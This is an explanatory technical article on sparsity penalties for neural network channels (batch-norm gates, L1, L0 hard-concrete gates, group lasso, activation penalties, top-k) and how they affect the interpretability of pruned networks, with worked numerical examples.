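# Sparsity penalties on neural network channels and their effect on interpretability

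## Channels, redundancy and what it means for a network to be interpretable

A sparsity penalty is an extra term in a neural network's loss function, the quantity that training minimises. The term grows with the number or size of the parts the network keeps in use, so parts that do little to lower the rest of the loss tend to shrink towards zero. Engineers mostly use such penalties to make networks smaller and reduce the computation they need. Researchers have also long hoped that a network with fewer working parts is easier to understand. The survey *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021) traces this hope to work from the late 1980s on models with tens to hundreds of parameters, which seemed easier to interpret after trimming. The survey leaves open whether the same holds for models with millions or billions of parameters.

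### Channels

The part in question is usually a channel, and the plainest place to see one is a convolutional layer, the building block of many image-recognition networks. Take a colour photograph, which has three input channels (red, green and blue), and a layer with four filters. Each filter holds one 3 × 3 grid of weights, or kernel, for each input channel, which makes 27 weights. At every position in the photograph the layer multiplies the 27 values under the filter by the 27 weights and adds up the products. The sums, laid out by position, form a new image, the feature map. Four filters give four feature maps, and each map is one channel of the layer's output. In symbols, the value of output channel j at position (k, l) is

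o(j, k, l) = Σₘ Σₚ Σ_q x(m, k+p, l+q) · W(j, m, p, q)

where m runs over the input channels and p and q over the rows and columns of the kernel. An activation function then follows, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero.

Deleting a channel removes both the weights that produce it and the weights in the next layer that are applied to it. Suppose the next layer has five filters. Each needs a nine-weight kernel for each of the four input channels, so the layer has 5 × 4 × 9 = 180 weights. Deleting one channel removes 45 of these, along with the 27 weights that produced it. *Channel Pruning for Accelerating Very Deep Neural Networks* (2017) relies on both reductions. In a fully connected layer, where each output is a single number rather than a map, a channel is what most people call a neuron.

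Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, have counterparts to convolutional channels, though they have no feature maps. A transformer holds one vector of numbers for each word or word fragment, and every layer updates the vector by adding its output to it. Each layer contains a small fully connected network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and a hidden neuron in the MLP is the closest match to a channel. An attention head, which copies information from other positions in the text, is a larger object because it outputs many numbers at once. Hoefler and colleagues still group heads with neurons and filters because one can remove a head whole. A residual channel is one coordinate of the vector that runs through the model, so removing it alters every layer, not just one as with an MLP neuron.

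### A gate on each channel

A gate is a number that multiplies a channel's output. Many convolutional networks already contain one, because they use batch normalisation, a technique that Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. For each channel, the network collects the values from all positions in the current batch of training images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. The result, x̂, has mean 0 and variance 1. The network then rescales it:

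y = γx̂ + β

Each feature map has its own scaling factor γ and its own shift β, and the network learns both along with its other weights.

Suppose a channel has normalised values of −1, 0.5 and 2 on three images, with γ = 2 and β = 0.5. Its outputs are −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. With γ = 0.1 they are 0.4, 0.55 and 0.7, and with γ = 0 the output is 0.5 for every image. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) shows that a channel with constant output can be removed with almost no effect on the network's output. The next layer would have multiplied the constant by its kernel, so adding that product to the next layer's bias has the same effect. If the kernel's weights sum to 3, the bias rises by 1.5. The replacement is exact except where the layer pads the borders of the image.

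The sparsity penalty is applied to γ, the scale factor in batch normalisation, because the size of a multiplier means little without normalisation. As Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, the network could otherwise shrink the multiplier and enlarge the filter's weights to produce the same output. Batch normalisation cancels the scale of the incoming weights, so γ measures how strongly the channel's signal varies. The next layer can still amplify a faint channel with larger weights, so a small γ is only a hint that the channel is unimportant, unless γ is exactly zero and there is no signal left to amplify.

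MLP neurons and attention heads have no γ of their own, but researchers can add one. *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (He and Xiao, 2023) describes a family of methods that add learnable gates as extra parameters and so do not need batch normalisation.

Closing gates is normally the first of three steps. Liu and colleagues train the network with a penalty on the γ values, prune it by deleting the channels whose γ falls below a threshold (the lowest 70%, for example), and then finetune the smaller network by training it a little longer. Finetuning lets the surviving channels take over work that the deleted ones did, so it affects which channels count as redundant.

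### Two kinds of redundancy

A channel can be redundant because it contributes nothing, or because another channel already supplies the same signal. The table shows an example in which the output is a weighted sum of two channels, computed for three images. Channel 1 has activations 1, 2 and 4. Channel 2 has unrelated activations, 5, 3 and 1, in the first row and is a copy of channel 1 in the other two rows.

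| Channel 2 is | Outgoing weights | Output | Channel 2 deleted | Deleted, its weight added to channel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignored | 2 and 0 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 |
| a copy | 1.5 and 0.5 | 2, 4, 8 | 1.5, 3, 6 | 2, 4, 8 |
| a copy, with opposed weights | 6 and −4 | 2, 4, 8 | 6, 12, 24 | 2, 4, 8 |

All three networks compute the same function, and one channel would be enough for each of them. Yet plain deletion works only in the first. The last row follows a construction by Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, who use it to prove that the two kinds of redundancy can occur separately. They call a unit "prunable" if the network can drop it without a significant change in output, and "redundant" if its activity is a linear combination of the activity of other units in its layer. (The second definition is wider than copying. A channel that always equals the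 sum of two others qualifies as well.)

*Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) restates a 1992 theorem of Sussmann about networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Under this theorem, such a network can lose a unit without changing its function only if some unit has an outgoing weight of zero, some unit has an incoming weight of zero and so outputs a constant, or two units have the same incoming weight and bias, up to a reversal of both signs.

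Trained networks rarely meet these conditions exactly. In *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*, Srinivas and Babu (2015) calculate how much the output changes when a neuron that nearly meets them is removed. If neuron j is removed and its outgoing weight a_j is added to neuron i's, the squared change in the output is a_j²(h_j − h_i)², where h is a neuron's activation. This is small when the outgoing weight is small or when the two neurons behave alike, so one score covers both kinds of redundancy. In a test on a spam-detection network with 20 hidden neurons, their method broke down completely when they deleted neurons without transferring the weights.

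Both kinds of redundancy occur in practice. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) observed in *Network Trimming* that many neurons in large networks output mostly zeros whatever the input. Casper and colleagues trained image classifiers at several widths and found that the kind of redundancy depended on details of training. In one set of networks, the wider versions were more robust to random deletion of units. In a second set, which differed only in the scale of the random initial weights, the wider versions instead developed units with strongly correlated activity.

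This matters to anyone who tries to explain a network by inspecting its channels. The usual test of a channel's role is ablation, which means replacing its activation with zero or its average to see what changes. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of interpretability methods, lists surplus neurons as a hazard because their contribution may be meaningless or may escape such tests. Ablation can also make an unneeded channel look important. In the last row of the table, ablating channel 2 triples the output, although the network doesn't need that channel.

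### Three kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" can describe a network's channels, its activations or its weights. The layer below has three inputs and four channels, with ReLU and no biases. Its activations are shown for three examples, P = (1, 0, 2), Q = (2, 2, 0) and R = (3, 1, 1).

| Channel | Weights on the three inputs | Activation on P | On Q | On R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
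| B | −1, 1, 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1, 2, −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel D shows channel sparsity. It is off for every input, so removing it would not change what the layer computes. Channel A shows weight sparsity, since two of its three connections are gone, but it is active on every example. Channels B and C have all their weights and show activation sparsity, since each is active on only one example. Deleting B because it is usually inactive would change what the network computes on P. The main distinction Hoefler and colleagues make is between model sparsity, which is the same for all inputs, and "ephemeral" sparsity, which is determined separately for each input.

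A finding about one kind of sparsity is therefore weak evidence about the others. Weight sparsity leaves fewer connections to trace but just as many channels to interpret. Channel sparsity reduces the number of channels but doesn't limit how many different things each remaining channel responds to. Activation sparsity leaves less to explain about any single input, but the network may have as many channels as before. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) pruned individual weights and kept every unit. They warn that removing whole filters might lead to completely different behaviour.

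Even the percentages are hard to compare, because the share of channels removed can differ widely from the share of weights removed. When Liu and colleagues removed 70% of the channels of VGGNet, a plain stack of convolutional layers, they also removed 88.5% of the weights, because most weights connect two channels and are removed if either channel is. Removing 60% of the channels of ResNet-164, which has shortcut connections between layers, cut the number of weights by only 35.2%.

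### Four things called interpretability

Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any process that describes a system's computations in terms humans can understand. This definition covers at least four different measurements.

Some researchers test whether individual channels match recognisable concepts. The standard tool is network dissection, which compares a channel's strongest activations with images in which people have labelled every pixel. If the activations cover 100 pixels, the label "dog" covers 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the ratio of overlap to union is 50/200, or 0.25. Frankle and Bau count a channel as interpretable if this ratio exceeds 0.05. The method can only find labelled concepts, and it works poorly on polysemantic channels, which respond to several unrelated concepts.

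An attribution map describes one decision rather than one channel. It is an image marking the pixels on which that decision is said to depend, commonly made by computing how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Räuker and colleagues caution that gradient-based explanations are only as good as this small-change approximation and do not establish causes by themselves.

Researchers who study circuits look for a small set of nodes (channels, heads or neurons) that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task when all other nodes are ablated. A circuit with fewer nodes leaves less to interpret, but there may still be nobody who can say what those nodes represent.

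The remaining approach is to test whether people who have seen an explanation predict the model's behaviour better, or correct its mistakes faster, than people who have not. Such tests can give unexpected results. One study in the survey by Räuker and colleagues found that ordinary images that strongly activate a neuron can help people predict its responses better than images synthesised for the purpose.

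A network can score well on one of these measures and badly on another. A channel that picks out dogs almost perfectly gets a high dissection score even if its outgoing weights are all zero and it therefore belongs to no circuit and affects no decision.

### Three hypotheses

Frankle and Bau set out three hypotheses about how pruning affects interpretability. Hypothesis A is that pruning makes no substantial difference until it removes so much that the network loses accuracy. Hypothesis B is that pruning helps, because surplus parameters only obscure the simpler function the network has learned. Hypothesis C is that pruning harms interpretability, because a large network has room to represent many human concepts in a detectable form, while a smaller one has to compress them, perhaps by superposition (storing more features than it has channels).

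Frankle and Bau framed Hypotheses A and B for pruning in general. For whole channels, the choice between them depends partly on whether one measures the number of interpretable channels or their share of the total. Frankle and Bau note that if the deleted filters were never necessary, the network would stay as interpretable as before but with a higher percentage of interpretable units. Suppose a layer has 100 channels, 40 of which match a concept, and a penalty switches off 50 of the other 60. Even if the surviving channels don't change, the number of interpretable channels stays at 40, which looks like Hypothesis A, while their share rises from 40% to 80%, which looks like Hypothesis B.

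## How a penalty drives a channel's gate to zero

Network Slimming, the method of Liu and colleagues, trains a network's weights and its channel gates together. It minimises

L = Σ ℓ(f(x, W), y) + λ Σ |γ|

The first sum is the ordinary training loss, which compares the network's prediction f(x, W) with the correct answer y for each training example. The second adds up the absolute values of the scaling factors γ, so it is an L1 penalty. Engineers choose the constant λ before training, and each unit of a scaling factor's absolute value adds λ to the total loss. The methods below are all meant to produce channel sparsity.

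### Why a gate stops at exactly zero

The L1 penalty has the same slope, λ, at γ = 0.8 as at γ = 0.0008. A squared penalty λγ² has slope 2λγ, which decreases as the gate shrinks, so it makes gates small without making them zero.

To find out when a gate closes, hold the rest of the network fixed and write E(γ) for the training loss as a function of one gate. Opening a closed gate by a small amount δ changes the training loss by about E′(0)δ and adds λ|δ| to the penalty. This can lower the total only if the training loss has a slope steeper than λ, so the gate stays at zero when

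|E′(0)| ≤ λ

A gate that stays open settles closer to zero than it would have without the penalty. Near its preferred value γ*, the training loss is roughly a parabola, ½h(γ − γ*)², where the curvature h measures how fast the loss rises as the gate moves away. For a positive gate the total slope is h(γ − γ*) + λ, which equals zero at γ = γ* − λ/h. If that value is negative, the gate stops at zero instead. With negative gates included, the solution is

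γ = sign(γ*) · max(|γ*| − λ/h, 0)

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. With a curvature of 1 and λ = 0.1, a gate that would be 0.05 without the penalty goes to 0, and one that would be 0.8 shrinks to 0.7. If the curvature is 4 instead, the first gate shrinks only to 0.025, because closing it completely would raise the training loss by more than it would lower the penalty.

Whether a training run drives gates to exactly zero depends on its update rule. Liu and colleagues use subgradient descent, which is gradient descent with the penalty's slope set to λ when γ is positive and −λ when γ is negative. With a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the penalty moves a gate by 0.001 at each step. If nothing else changes it, a gate at 0.0004 moves to −0.0006, then back to 0.0004, and keeps alternating. *Group Pruning using a Bounded-ℓp norm for Group Gating and Regularization* (Mummadi, Genewein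 et al., 2019) reports that gates trained with an L1 penalty came close to zero but never reached it. Network Slimming therefore needs a pruning threshold.

Ye and colleagues avoid the jumping by building soft thresholding into training. In the same example, their algorithm moves the gate 0.001 closer to zero after each ordinary gradient step, and sets it to exactly zero if it would otherwise cross zero. The gate at 0.0004 closes at once and stays closed until the training loss pushes it by more than 0.001 in a single step. *A Proximal Algorithm for Network Slimming* (2023) also follows a gradient step with soft thresholding of γ, for the original Network Slimming objective.

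### Shrinkage of the channels that stay

The penalty is meant to close the gate that would otherwise settle at 0.05, but it also lowers the other gate from 0.8 to 0.7, which weakens a channel that the network is going to keep. It can also make the channels to keep harder to distinguish from the channels to remove. In *Neuron-level Structured Pruning using Polarization Regularizer*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) plotted the scaling factors of a VGG-16 network after L1 training on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10. The values were densely clustered around the pruning threshold, so channels with nearly equal gates fell on opposite sides of it.

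Their remedy is a penalty that pushes gates apart. They restrict each gate to the range from 0 to an upper bound a and use

R(γ) = t Σ |γᵢ| − Σ |γᵢ − γ̄|

where γ̄ is the average gate and t is a constant. The first term is the L1 penalty. The second rewards distance from the average. If a share ρ of the gates sits at a and the rest at 0, the penalty per gate is a[tρ − 2ρ(1 − ρ)], which is smallest at ρ = ½ − t/4 for t between −2 and 2. Zhuang and colleagues prove that an arrangement of this kind minimises the penalty, up to rounding to a whole number of gates. With t = 1.2, a fifth of the gates go to a and four fifths to 0. Once two gates in ten are above the average, the penalty pushes those two up with a slope of 0.4 and the other eight down with a slope of 1.6 (both multiplied by λ).

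The theorem describes only the penalty. In a real network, the training loss also acts on the gates. Zhuang and colleagues have no formula for the share of gates that go to zero, so they search for values of λ and t that save as much computation as they want. The polarised gates still form separate peaks in a histogram, and the method places the threshold in the first dip to the right of zero.

In *Pruning-aware Sparse Regularization for Network Pruning*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) penalise only the channels they intend to delete, to avoid shrinking the others. They compared the scaling factors of ResNet-50 after normal training and after training with a sparsity penalty. The distribution of factors had one peak after normal training and two after sparsity training, one near zero and one for the important channels. The peak for the important channels had also moved towards zero. They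 call this over-regularisation and argue that it limits what the network can fit.

MaskSparsity trains in two rounds. The first applies the penalty to every gate and marks those that end below a threshold. The second restarts from the original weights and applies the penalty only to the marked gates. In the earlier example, the gate whose best value without the penalty is 0.05 still closes, and the other stays at 0.8. But the first round chooses which channels to remove using the ordinary L1 penalty, so any mistakes in that choice carry over to the second.

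Mummadi and colleagues replace the penalty |γ| with 1 − exp(−|γ|/σ), which rises steeply near zero and then levels off. With σ = 0.1, its slope at γ = 0.05 is about 1,800 times its slope at γ = 0.8, so it barely shrinks the large gate. As σ approaches zero, the penalty approaches the L0 penalty, which counts the open gates.

### Two channels that carry the same signal

So far, each gate has had its own value that minimizes the training loss. When two channels carry identical signals, only their combined contribution affects the loss. Suppose their gates are g₁ and g₂, and the training loss is ½(1 − g₁ − g₂)². The loss is zero whenever the gates add up to 1, so the second channel is unnecessary.

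Under an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1, the total loss depends only on the sum s = g₁ + g₂ as long as neither gate is negative. It equals ½(1 − s)² + 0.1s, which is smallest at s = 0.9. The gates can be any nonnegative pair that sums to 0.9, such as 0.9 and 0 or 0.45 and 0.45. The table compares this with a squared penalty, 0.1(g₁² + g₂²), and an L0 penalty of 0.1 for each open gate. Each entry is the lowest total loss for that arrangement.

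| Penalty | One channel open | Both open, equal gates | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.095 (gate 0.9) | 0.095 (gates 0.45) | neither |
| Squared | 0.083 (gate 0.83) | 0.045 (gates 0.45) | both open |
| L0 | 0.100 (gate 1) | 0.200 (gates 0.5) | one open |

The squared penalty divides the work evenly between two channels because the squares of two small gates add up to less than the square of one large gate. The L0 penalty keeps only one channel, at full strength. The L1 penalty is the same however the work is divided, so the outcome depends on where training starts. Under L1, both gates receive the same gradient, so the gap between them never changes. If both start at 0.5, both end at 0.45, and neither gets close to zero.

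An L1 penalty on gates is good at removing channels that contribute nothing, but it does not necessarily remove duplicates. Real channels are rarely exact copies, and a small difference in quality can lead training to favor one of them. Still, a network pruned with L1 may contain several channels that carry much the same signal, and someone who inspects them one by one will find the same concept more than once.

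### The rescaling loophole

The calculations above held the next layer's weights fixed. In training those weights change too, so the network can reduce the penalty without closing any gate. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Shrinking a channel's γ and its shift β by a factor of 100 therefore makes its output 100 times smaller, and the next layer can compensate with weights 100 times larger. A channel with γ = 0.8, β = 0.2 and an outgoing weight of 1 has the same effect on the next layer as one with γ = 0.008, β = 0.002 and an outgoing weight of 100. At λ = 0.1, this change lowers the channel's penalty from 0.08 to 0.0008. Ye and colleagues show that in a deep linear network this kind of rescaling can bring an L1 penalty below any positive number while every weight stays nonzero.

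If batch normalisation also follows the next layer, that layer's weights do not even have to grow. Khetan and Karnin (2020), in *PruneNet*, point out that all the γ and β values in a layer can shrink together, because the next normalisation divides out the common scale. They conclude that the penalty has no real effect when all the parameters train together, as in Network Slimming.

That conclusion is too strong in practice. Liu and colleagues deleted most of the channels in some networks, with little or no loss of accuracy after finetuning. A common rescaling also lowers every gate in a layer by the same factor, so it cannot explain why Jiang and colleagues saw the gates separate into two peaks. The possibility of rescaling does cast some doubt on their diagnosis of over-regularisation, since the important gates could have shrunk while later layers compensated. Ye and colleagues suggest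 that such rescalings are less harmful than they seem because gradient descent is very inefficient at finding them.

They also use rescaling deliberately. Before pruning a trained network, they multiply its γ values by a factor such as 0.01 and divide the next layer's weights by the same factor. This leaves the network's function unchanged but starts the gates near zero, so the penalty can close them sooner. Their rule of thumb is to start with gates about 100 times as large as the amount one soft-thresholding step removes. After pruning, they reverse the rescaling. For ResNet-101, they report that pruning then takes 5 to 10 passes through the data, whereas training from scratch might take more than a hundred.

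Khetan and Karnin first rescale a trained network so that the weights leaving each channel have the same overall size, and move the difference into the gate, γ. They then apply the penalty while holding the convolutional weights and normalisation statistics fixed, so these cannot compensate for a smaller gate, and shrinking a gate weakens its channel. They delete the channels with the smallest gates, train briefly without the penalty to undo the shrinkage, and repeat.

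### What weight decay changes

Most networks train with weight decay, a squared penalty on the weights, and this makes the exchange costly. How much it changes follows from a small model (a derivation made here, not taken from a paper). Let a channel have gate γ and one outgoing weight w, both positive, and let its contribution to the output be their product c = γw. The two penalties on the channel add up to

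λγ + (μ/2)w²

where μ is the strength of weight decay. To find the cheapest way of producing a given c, substitute w = c/γ, which gives λγ + μc²/(2γ²). The slope with respect to γ is zero when γ³ = μc²/λ. At that point the weight-decay term is exactly half the gate term, so the least cost is (3/2)λγ, or

(3/2) λ^(2/3) μ^(1/3) c^(2/3)

Rescaling can no longer make the penalty vanish. The penalty now grows with c^(2/3) rather than in proportion to c, so it favours sparsity more than L1 does. With λ = μ = 0.1, one channel that contributes 1 has a penalty of 0.15, while two duplicates that contribute ½ each have a combined penalty of 0.189. Different splits between duplicates no longer have the same penalty, and an even split is unstable, because after any small imbalance, shifting more of the contribution to the stronger channel reduces the total penalty.

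In the same model, a closed gate tends to stay closed because the slope of the training loss at γ = 0 is proportional to the outgoing weight w. While the gate is closed, the gradient of the training loss with respect to w is zero, so weight decay shrinks w, and the slope soon falls below λ and stays there.

The model leaves out β and assumes that the size of w matters. If batch normalisation follows the next layer, it cancels each filter's overall scale, so weight decay has much less effect. The sparsity that a given λ produces therefore depends on weight decay and the placement of normalisation, as well as on how many channels are redundant.

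### What a closed channel still sends on

A closed channel still outputs the constant described earlier. With ReLU, this constant is β if β is positive and zero otherwise. Folding it into the next layer's bias works if that layer has a bias and no normalisation. For a layer with batch normalisation, Ye and colleagues change the stored mean instead. In the earlier example, deleting the channel lowers every sum in the next layer by 1.5. Lowering the stored mean by the same amount, for example from 4 to 2.5, keeps the normalised values unchanged.

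The replacement is inexact at padded borders because the padding is filled with zeros, not the constant. In a corner, only four of the nine weights in a 3 × 3 kernel fall on the map, so the constant contributes less there than in the middle. Ye and colleagues rely on finetuning to correct this error.

The constant can also mislead anyone who tests a channel by ablation. Replacing the closed channel with zero removes the 1.5 and may change the network's answer, even though the channel carries no information about the image. Replacing it with its average does not change the answer.

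### Random gates that can be exactly zero

The L0 penalty handled duplicates well and caused no shrinkage, but gradient descent cannot use it directly because the count of open gates is flat everywhere except at zero, where it jumps. A network with n gates also has 2ⁿ combinations of open and closed gates, too many to search when n is large. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) solves this by making the gates random during training. Each gate has a probability of being open, and the penalty is the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly with those probabilities.

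It is difficult to design a random gate that is often exactly 0 or 1 but still lets gradients through. The hard-concrete gate solves this problem and has one learned parameter, log α. For each batch of training examples, the network computes a gate value z in four steps.

1. Draw a random number u evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + log α)/τ). The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A larger log α makes larger values of s more likely. The constant τ, or temperature, is 2/3 in their experiments, and values below 1 push s towards the two ends.
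3. Stretch the result from the range (0, 1) to the range (−0.1, 1.1) by computing 1.2s − 0.1.
4. Clip it, so that negative values become exactly 0 and values above 1 become exactly 1.

Here are three draws for a gate with log α = 0.

| u | s | After stretching | Gate z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| 0.95 | 0.988 | 1.086 | 1 |

Stretching makes exact zeros possible, since s itself never reaches 0. For draws that land between 0 and 1, a small change in log α changes z slightly, so gradient descent can use these draws to adjust log α.

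The chance that a gate is open has a simple formula. The stretched value is positive when s is above 1/12, which happens when log u − log(1 − u) is above τ log(1/11) − log α. Since u is even between 0 and 1, the probability of this is

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid(log α − τ log(0.1/1.1)) ≈ sigmoid(log α + 1.6)

At log α = 0 the gate is open 83% of the time, at −3 about 20%, and at −5 about 3%. The penalty is λ times the sum of all the gates' probabilities of being open, and gradient descent lowers it by reducing log α. *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same formula with one gate per weight, which produces weight sparsity. Louizos and colleagues use one gate per feature map in convolutional layers, shared by all positions in the image, and one per input neuron in fully connected layers.

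After training, Louizos and colleagues replace each random gate with a fixed value, 1.2 × sigmoid(log α) − 0.1, clipped as before. This value is zero whenever log α is below about −2.4, so the final network turns off every channel that was open in less than 31% of the training draws. Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, instead use the median of the random gate, which turns off every channel that was open in less than half of the draws.

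The penalty depends only on whether a gate is open, not on the size of the weights behind it. Two duplicate channels incur twice the penalty of one, so the penalty favors dropping one of them, although gradient descent may not find that solution.

The quantity being penalized also affects which channels close. In the method of Louizos and colleagues, each open gate adds a penalty of λ times the number of weights it controls. They trained a small digit classifier with 784 input pixels and hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. A gate on a pixel controls 300 weights, one on a neuron in the first hidden layer controls 100, and one on a neuron in the second controls 10. Training kept 219 pixels, 214 neurons in the first hidden layer and all 100 in the second. When they set λ separately for each layer, 266, 88 and 33 remained. Ye and colleagues, like Khetan and Karnin, also set the penalty by layer,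 based on memory or computation. Whether a channel is kept or removed may therefore simply reflect how heavily it was penalized.

### A target in place of λ

With any of these penalties, engineers have to guess which λ will give the sparsity they want. Gallego-Posada and colleagues found this especially hard with hard-concrete gates. When they trained ResNet-18 on a dataset of small images, more than 80% of the gates stayed open as λ rose through several orders of magnitude, and then the share suddenly fell below 40%.

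Some levels of sparsity may be impossible to reach with any λ. For example, two channels might be useful mainly together, so that the training loss is 1 with neither, 0.7 with one and 0 with both. An L0 penalty adds λ for each channel kept, making the totals 1, 0.7 + λ and 2λ. Keeping one channel gives a lower total than keeping none only if λ is below 0.3, and a lower total than keeping both only if λ is above 0.7, so no λ makes it optimal to keep exactly one. The optimal number of channels drops from two to zero as λ rises past 0.5.

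Gallego-Posada and colleagues therefore let engineers set the sparsity directly. Training minimises the expected training loss on the condition that the expected share of open gates is at most a target ε, for the whole network or for each layer. λ becomes a quantity that the algorithm adjusts after every step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(share open − ε))

where η is a step size. With a target of 0.5 and η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.04 while 90% of the gates are open and by only 0.01 once 60% are. By the time the network meets the target, λ may have built up so much that it goes on closing gates. To prevent this, they reset λ to zero as soon as the share of open gates is within the target. The share may swing above and below the target for a while, but in their experiments it soon settled.

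A target makes the number of channels predictable but doesn't show how many the task needs. If the target is too low, the network has to shut off useful channels. If it is too high, the penalty stops pushing gates toward zero once the network meets the target, and unneeded channels can stay on.

### Group lasso

An older approach does without gates and penalises the filters themselves. Group lasso, which He and Xiao describe as the common choice for this purpose, adds up the lengths of the filters:

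λ Σᵢ ‖Fᵢ‖

where ‖Fᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in filter i. Because the penalty does not square this length, it acts on whole filters as L1 acts on single numbers. For a training loss of curvature 1, the solution is soft thresholding of the length. Take a filter with just two weights, 0.3 and 0.4, whose length is 0.5. With λ = 0.1 the length becomes 0.4, and the weights become 0.24 and 0.32. A filter with weights 0.03 and 0.04 has length 0.05, so both weights go to zero together. An ordinary L1 penalty on the weights would treat each one separately and could leave every filter with a few nonzero weights, in which case no channel would be off.

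Group lasso shrinks the filters that remain, just as L1 shrinks gates, and its penalty is also the same however weight is divided between two copies of a filter. Liu and colleagues also object that it needs an extra gradient for every filter weight, while Network Slimming needs one per channel. Batch normalisation causes a more basic problem. Ye and colleagues note that it cancels the scale of the filter before it, so training can shrink all the filters without changing the network's output. This lowers the penalty without making any channel less active.

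## What a penalty on activations does, and why sparsity could help or harm interpretability

A gate penalty charges a network for keeping a channel, however rarely the channel is active. An activation penalty charges for use. For a layer with N channels and a batch of M examples, it adds

λ · (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ |a(m, n)|

to the loss, where a(m, n) is the activation of channel n on example m. This is λ times the average absolute activation. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, apply it to the MLP neurons of language models and average over the layers as well. In their model with 1.5 billion parameters, each layer has 5,632 neurons. Without the penalty, an average of 911 are active on any one word fragment, and at the strength they recommend, 29.

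The penalty averages over channels, so doubling a layer's width halves the penalty on each channel. To keep the arithmetic simple, λ in the examples below is the penalty on one channel per unit of that channel's average activation.

### How the penalty turns a channel off

A ReLU channel adds a bias b to the weighted sum of its inputs before applying the ReLU. A small increase in b raises the activation on examples where the channel is active and leaves it at zero on the others. The slope of the penalty with respect to b is therefore λ times the share of examples on which the channel is active, and gradient descent on the penalty lowers b in proportion to that slope.

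Suppose the sum, including the bias, is 1.2, 0.3, −0.5 and −2 on four examples, and both λ and the learning rate are 0.1. The channel is active on half the examples, so each step lowers the bias by 0.1 × 0.1 × ½ = 0.005. After 60 steps the second example no longer activates the channel, and the bias then falls by only 0.0025 per step. If nothing opposed the penalty, the first example would stop activating the channel after another 360 steps.

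The training loss normally opposes it. The bias stops falling when one more unit of activation would lower the training loss by exactly λ, averaged over the examples that still activate the channel. The penalty also changes the incoming weights, so that inputs that used to activate the channel activate it less strongly. Cetin and colleagues use MLPs without biases, so changing the incoming weights is the only way to turn a neuron off.

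### Why a dead channel stays dead

Once the sum is negative on every example, small changes to the bias or the incoming weights no longer affect the output. The training loss and the penalty then both have zero gradient with respect to them, so gradient descent doesn't change them. The outgoing weights get no gradient either, because they multiply zero. A gate at zero, by contrast, can still reopen as long as its outgoing weight is not zero.

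A dead channel can become active again if earlier layers change and send it different inputs. Weight decay helps less because, if it shrinks the weights and the bias in the same proportion, the sum moves closer to zero but stays negative. Cetin and colleagues tried to revive dead neurons directly by giving new starting values to the weights that control whether they are active. The average number of active neurons stayed at 29, and average accuracy on their tests rose from 46.2% to 46.6%, too small a change to show that the revived neurons were useful.

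Much of the other evidence about dying channels comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that researchers train on the activations of another model. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a code z with many units, few of them active, and then rebuilds x from the code. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give its usual loss as

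‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The units are not channels of the original model, but a unit that never activates loses its gradient in the same way. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) tests penalties that apply only to units active somewhere in the current batch. Without that restriction, the number of dead units rose in nearly every configuration.

### Top-k selection

Top-k selection sets the number of active channels directly. The layer keeps the k largest activations on each input and replaces the rest with zero. With k = 2, activations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0. An L1 penalty that lowers every activation by 0.3 would turn them into 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so it shrinks the channels it keeps, while top-k does not. On a second input with activations of 0.35, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the penalty would leave one channel active at 0.05, but top-k would still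 keep two, because k stays the same however easy or hard the input is.

Channels also die under top-k, because a channel gets no gradient on inputs where it is outside the top k. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) counts a unit as dead if it has not reached the top k in the last 5 million vectors, and adds an auxiliary loss to revive dead units. Reviving them took much longer when k was small.

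In *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification*, Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) compared the two methods on a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units, attached to a small image model. They lowered k from 500 to 50 during training for top-k, and raised λ for L1. The table gives the share of units that ended up active on fewer than 0.1% of the test images.

| Images | Top-k, k = 50 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
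| Simple grey shapes (dSprites) | 34.4% | 41.7% |
| Coloured scenes (Shapes3D) | 62.7% | 90.6% |

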